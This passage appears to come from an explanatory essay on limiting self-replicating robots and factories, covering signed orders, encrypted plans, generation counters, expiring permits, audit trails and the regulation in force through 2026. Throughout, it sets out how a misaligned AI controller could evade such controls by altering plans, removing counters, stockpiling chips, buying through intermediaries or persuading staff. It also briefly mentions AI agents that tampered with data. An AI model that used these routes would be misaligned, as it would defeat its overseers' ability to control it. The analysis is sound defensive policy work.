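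*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) suggests encrypting the instructions broadcast to the machines. That keeps outsiders from hijacking them but wouldn't stop an AI that holds the key. It would be better to let the AI plan the work but have a separate device, which the AI can't reprogram, sign each order to build a robot, with a limit of 100 a month. The machines would ignore unsigned orders. This follows the security principle of least privilege, which gives every program only the access it needs. The AI could still persuade somebody to raise the limit, or design a machine that doesn't check signatures, though it would need the parts to build that machine.

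### Blueprints that a copying error destroys

The Foresight guidelines recommend that a machine carrying its own plan encrypt it, so that any copying error turns the plan into nonsense. A checksum also catches errors, but the machine has to run the check and act on the result. With suitable encryption, a damaged plan is useless even if the checking circuit has failed.

Ordinary encryption often isn't suitable. In counter mode, a common method, one wrong bit in the encrypted file produces one wrong bit in the plan, so it gives no protection. With cipher block chaining, another method, the same error typically garbles 16 bytes, changes one bit in the next block and leaves the rest readable. The designer would need a method that mixes the whole file together.

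A fault might also disable the part that prevents evolution. For machines that reproduce by inspecting themselves, Freitas and Merkle suggest spreading the controls throughout the body, so that a copy without them doesn't work.

If the building plan is encrypted, an AI controller probably has the key, because it has to read the plan to build from it. It could decrypt the plan, change it and encrypt it again. A digital signature works better because people can keep the signing key while the machines only check the signature. But every improvement then has to wait for approval. In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin argue that designers can't foresee every situation a machine will meet in the real world, so machines that can learn or evolve may be easier to design. Signed plans would therefore suit a factory much better than an unexplored planet.

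### Dates and counters

A termination date works best as a calendar date that every copy inherits unchanged. If each robot instead stops two years after it starts, it may have built several others by then, and each of those can run for two years from its own start.

An alternative is a generation counter, which limits how many generations of copies can be made. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) bases one on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten when a cell divides. Human cells can divide about 50 times, a maximum biologists call the Hayflick limit. In *To evolve or not to evolve*, Ellery and the computer scientist Agoston Eiben describe lunar machines that each make two copies per generation for 13 generations. If every machine keeps working, the population triples each generation and reaches about 1.6 million.

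If copying resets the counter by mistake once in a million copies, the chance of at least one reset among 1.6 million copies is about 80 per cent. If each machine has two independent counters and won't start unless they agree, both would have to reset in the same copy for the safeguard to fail, and the chance of that is about one in 600,000 across all the copies.

Cancer cells get past the limit on how often they can divide by switching on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. Ellery concludes that replication counters in machines are vulnerable to a similar runaway. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) gives a more optimistic view, estimating that exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, which is few by biological standards.

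A rough calculation supports this. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, and about two in five people develop cancer. At the same failure rate per copy, the chance of runaway replication in 100 billion copies would be about four in a million. But engineers would first have to match the reliability of cells, which have several layers of repair and can destroy themselves when repair fails.

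An AI with access to the software can change the date or leave out the counter. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose a safeguard that is harder to remove. AI systems would depend on digital permits that expire after a short time, so the issuer could shut the systems down by not issuing new ones, without having to send a stop command that a machine might ignore.

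### Records and closed sites

An audit trail shows people how many copies of a machine there are, though it doesn't stop the machine. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) call for a compulsory data recorder in every robot, like an aircraft's flight recorder, partly because evolving robots might stop sharing their data. An AI controller might deliberately withhold its data or tamper with it, as OpenAI's agents tried to do, so the records should be kept where the controller can't change them. Inspectors could also compare the records with suppliers' invoices. If a company has delivered 1,000 sets of motors and the factory reports 900 robots, inspectors can look for the other 100 sets.

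Eiben and colleagues also propose reproduction centres, which would be the only places where anyone could make new robots. Staff could limit the number made each day, test each robot before release and close the centre if something went wrong, but existing robots would keep running. *Embodied artificial evolution*, an earlier paper by Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, compares a sealed site to a laboratory for dangerous germs and notes that a sealed site rules out uses where the machines have to live outside, such as waste-eating organisms.

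The conditions a machine needs to operate can also confine it. Freitas and Merkle point out that some molecular manufacturing might need the temperature of liquid nitrogen, about −196°C, and such a process would stop outside the laboratory.

Ellery and Eiben reject fully centralised production because it gives up much of the benefit of self-replication. That loss would matter to someone who wants exponential growth, but not to today's robot makers, who already build their robots in a few factories.

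Walls do little to contain an AI that can talk to staff or get onto a network, as those agents did. Eiben and colleagues worry that people could grow fond of robots with big eyes or appealing sounds and refuse to switch them off. A persuasive AI might also convince people not to switch the robots off, so the people who can close the centre should probably not be the ones who work with the AI every day.

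If machines did escape, the predator machines that NASA's team suggested might not eliminate them. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) applies the standard Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, in which both populations rise and fall in cycles. The length of a cycle is about:

T = 2π√(τ₁τ₂)

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the characteristic replication times of prey and predators. If τ₁ is one year and τ₂ is three months, a cycle takes about three years. People could break the cycle by building more predators when prey became scarce, but they would have to keep paying for machines that had little to hunt.

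### Parts that only outsiders can supply

Biologists already use a similar safeguard, making organisms depend on an ingredient they can't produce. Freitas and Merkle describe gut bacteria engineered without the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. The bacteria die within 72 hours outside the gut, where they can't get thymidine. Vitamin parts could restrain a robot in much the same way. If it can't make a motor or chip that it needs, it can't finish a copy without being supplied one, even if its software fails. This is probably the most dependable limit on a simple malfunction.

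How well withholding a part would limit an AI depends on the part. Ellery and Eiben chose raw materials as the "kill switches" for their lunar machines. One is salt from Earth, which the machines need to make glass, silicones and some magnets. The other is a central supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium near the Moon's south pole, needed for motors, tool steel and vacuum tubes. Withholding either would stop replication, but Ellery and Eiben warn that the central supply would become a traffic bottleneck as the population grew.

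But an AI that can redesign the machine might remove its need for a scarce element or get the element from a poorer source. NASA's 1980 design, for example, used no copper and got its chlorine from lunar soil. Dependence on salt from Earth is therefore a safeguard only until somebody works out a process that doesn't need it.

Chips are much harder to do without, because the AI runs on them and vacuum tubes couldn't replace them. Very few companies can make the most advanced processors. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest features. An AI could not build a replacement for either company without being noticed. If chips were supplied at a fixed rate, the number of robots that needed them could grow only linearly, as with any other imported part.

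Chips are easy to stockpile, however. At five grams each, 100,000 processors weigh half a tonne and would fit in a van, while 100,000 humanoids weigh about 6,000 tonnes. An AI that expected people to cut off its supply could order extra chips early. To prevent this, suppliers would have to limit deliveries to perhaps a month's production from the start, before anyone had reason to distrust the buyer.

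Withholding chips also affects only new robots. Existing ones would keep working until they wore out, which might take years. Tegmark and Omohundro's permits could solve both problems if processors couldn't run without them. With 30-day permits, the stockpile and the fleet would be useless within a month of the last permit. The chips would have to check the permits in circuits that the AI couldn't alter, and the AI could still get round the system by using the ordinary chips already in use.

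A robot body doesn't necessarily need an advanced chip. A cheap microcontroller can run a joint, and the semiconductor industry sells about a trillion devices a year. If the robots take their commands by radio, the powerful processors can all be in a data centre. A limit on advanced chips would then restrict the computing available to control robots more than it would restrict the number of bodies. To limit the number of bodies, it may be better to restrict magnets and precision gearboxes. China's export licences for magnets, for example, delayed Tesla's Optimus robot.

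Suppliers also have to know when to refuse an order. American export controls on AI chips, in force in various forms since 2022, depend largely on where the chips are going, and smugglers have evaded them. An AI could buy parts through one or more ordinary companies. To notice this, makers of chips, magnets and gearboxes would have to check what their customers were building and compare records with each other.

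This protection would weaken as robots took over the suppliers' work. If robots could make even the lithography machines, outside suppliers would have nothing left to withhold, and only the other safeguards would remain.

Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if it can't survive mutation or evolve, and doesn't compete with living things for resources. A humanoid robot could meet the first condition and still multiply on the orders of a misaligned AI, because following those orders requires no mutation. To work against such an AI, a limit must rely on something people keep out of its reach, such as a signing key, a power switch or a part it can't make.

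Ellery and Eiben argue that partial control is more dangerous than none, because it gives an illusion of control. That seems too pessimistic. A generation counter that an AI could remove would still stop an ordinary broken robot, so it would be worth having as long as its owners didn't mistake it for protection against the AI.

### From the Foresight guidelines to Asilomar

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that intelligent, self-replicating nanoscale robots could endanger humanity. He wanted people to give up developing such technology. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama also called for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004).

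The Foresight Institute preferred self-regulation. Its guidelines came out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and version 3.7 appeared in June 2000. Besides setting design limits, they state that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They also propose cheaper insurance for companies that comply, an incentive Joy himself had suggested. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed Freitas and Merkle, was the first company to support the guidelines publicly.

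The guidelines cover physical replication, but they are voluntary and concern molecular machines. The participants didn't endorse a treaty. They feared that a ban would leave the technology to the few who ignored it.

According to a briefing document for an April 2003 hearing at the U.S. House of Representatives, many experts considered Joy's predictions science fiction. Witnesses before the House Science Committee included self-replicating systems among the dangers of nanotechnology, but expected that danger only well into the future. On 7 May the House passed its nanotechnology bill by 405 votes to 19 (NIH, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*). The bill required a study of whether safe nanotechnology needed standards, with self-replicating machines first on the list of topics.

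The Act signed in December 2003 required a study but did not regulate replicators. One clause covered the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly", and a separate clause on responsible development still listed self-replicating nanoscale machines, though Congress had removed the distribution of molecular manufacturing technology from that list. Freitas and Merkle complain that the final law covered only the feasibility of self-assembly, but this is true only of the first clause. In 2006 the National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing could achieve.

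Freitas and Merkle went further in 2004 and called for national and international law to prohibit replicators that are not inherently safe. In 2000, Freitas had proposed a moratorium on machines that forage and reproduce by themselves, with exemptions for biological work and software simulations. Freitas and Merkle wanted a narrow ban, much as governments treat road flares, fireworks and nuclear weapons differently although all of them burn or explode. Their proposal never became law.

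Jacobstein's 2006 version of the Foresight guidelines defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains the machinery to build another and the instructions for doing so. A robot factory that received its plans from an AI in a distant data centre might fall outside that definition, even if no person was involved.

European lawmakers considered larger robots too. In a 2016 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, the legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans warned that self-replicating robots, especially nanorobots, might be hard to control, and called for "strict external control" of the research. In February 2017 the Parliament asked the European Commission, in a resolution on robotics, to propose legislation. Neither the study nor the resolution was legally binding.

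AI researchers reached a similar position in January 2017 at a conference in Asilomar, California, organised by the Future of Life Institute. Principle 22 of the resulting Asilomar AI Principles calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. The wording could cover robots as well as software, but the principle is voluntary and doesn't specify the measures.

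### What the law covers in late 2026

There appears to be no law in force in the European Union or the United States that specifically bans or licenses physical self-replication. Existing rules apply to particular parts of the process:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover replication? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies fully from 20 January 2027; an older directive applies until then | Covers the safety of each physical machine, not copying as such | Yes |
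| EU AI Act | Partly in force; main high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Mentions AI models that copy themselves, which is software | Yes, but the passage on copying is only explanatory |
| ISO 10218, for industrial robots | Revised in 2025 | No, it covers physical safety at work | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance actively, including humanoids | Development began by 2025 | No, it concerns physical safety | No, unless a law or contract adopts it |
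| Outer Space Treaty | In force since 1967 | No specific rule, but it covers activities and objects in space | Yes, for the countries that joined |
| US frontier AI proposals | Three major proposals in Congress | Mainly software, with possible effects on robots | No |

The Machinery Regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for a machine, and the manufacturer must be a person or an organisation. If a robot in a European factory built a copy of itself, the company that put the copy into service would presumably be its manufacturer and have to show that it was safe. That would partly close what Eiben and colleagues call the responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and nobody is clearly answerable. The Regulation also requires independent assessment of certain safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour.

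EU machinery law sets no limit on how many safe machines a company can build. It also exempts machines specially made for research and temporary use in laboratories. Robots like Columbia's would probably be exempt, even though new forms of replication are most likely to be demonstrated in a laboratory.

The AI Act comes closest to mentioning the problem. Its introductory text lists models "making copies of themselves" among the possible risks of powerful general-purpose AI, along with their ability to control physical systems. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce such systemic risks. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, The National Law Review reported that month. None of these duties sets a limit on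 robot production.

Industrial robot standards deal with dangers such as collisions and unexpected movement. They call for emergency stops, which would also help people stop a robot that was building unwanted copies. However, cutting the power to a humanoid can make it fall on someone. The standard for balancing robots is meant to deal with that kind of hazard, but a robot could meet it and still build any number of other robots.

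The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and continually supervise their companies' activities in space, which would include running a self-replicating factory on the Moon. The treaty also mentions ownership of objects "constructed on a celestial body". But the conventions on registration and liability refer to space objects and the states that launch them. A copy of the factory built on the Moon from lunar metal would never have been launched, so lawyers could disagree about how those conventions apply to it.

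The AI-policy publication Transformer reported in December 2026 that the three US proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous AI models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. That might cover damage from robots that a model had built without permission, but the bill would not directly license the factory that made them.

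California already has a law on frontier AI, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of losing control of their models. Like the federal proposals, it regulates AI developers but has no specific rule on machines that reproduce.

### Whether to regulate now

Eiben and colleagues argue that waiting for problems to appear would probably mean acting too late. In 2021 they expected the first robots that could reproduce and evolve at least partly by themselves within a decade. Exponential growth strengthens their case because it leaves little time to react. Rules would also be easier to introduce early. Nobody sells free-living replicators, so banning them would put no company out of business, and chip makers could build in permit checks more easily before there were millions of robots.

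Supporters of early rules often cite the guidelines for genetic engineering that the US National Institutes of Health issued in the 1970s. Scientists widely accepted them, and the agency relaxed them as experience grew. The comparison is imperfect because researchers could already recombine DNA when they wrote those rules and so had real experiments to assess, while a self-replicating factory is still only a design.

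Freeman Dyson thought the Foresight guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", though he expected people could relax them later. Heavy restrictions can delay useful work. Freitas and Merkle quote an account in which American limits on genetically engineered oil-eating microbes set back the biological clean-up of oil by a few years. They add that people have long managed living replicators, including farm animals and yeast, and now make insulin with engineered bacteria.

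As a more dramatic example, the law professor Glenn Reynolds suggests in Freitas and Merkle that Britain's 1875 ban on private experiments with explosives and rockets is why German missiles later hit London, rather than British missiles hitting Germany. The argument has some merit, because Wernher von Braun, who led the development of the V-2 missile, started out in an amateur rocket club. But the V-2 also needed an army's budget, and Britain could have paid for its own programme without legalising private experiments.

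The better argument for waiting is that early rules may cover the wrong kind of machine. In 2000 the main worry was a molecular device that carried the plans for building itself. The robots of 2026 are large, come from ordinary factories and increasingly take their instructions from AI. A detailed licensing system designed in 2000 would hardly apply to them.

This is a good reason to avoid writing technical designs into law now, but not a reason to delay collecting information. Governments could require robot makers to report how much of their production runs without people, and ask suppliers of important parts to keep records of unusual orders. Stricter rules could then apply once robots reach an agreed level of independence.

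Regulators would need to set that level carefully, because a law that applied to any robot that assembles a copy of itself would have covered the Johns Hopkins vehicle of 2003, which was harmless. A more useful threshold might be a group of robots that makes most of its own parts, measured by mass, and produces two generations without human labour. Regulators could test for that in a factory, and they would not have to decide whether the machines were nanorobots, humanoids or something nobody had thought of in 2000.
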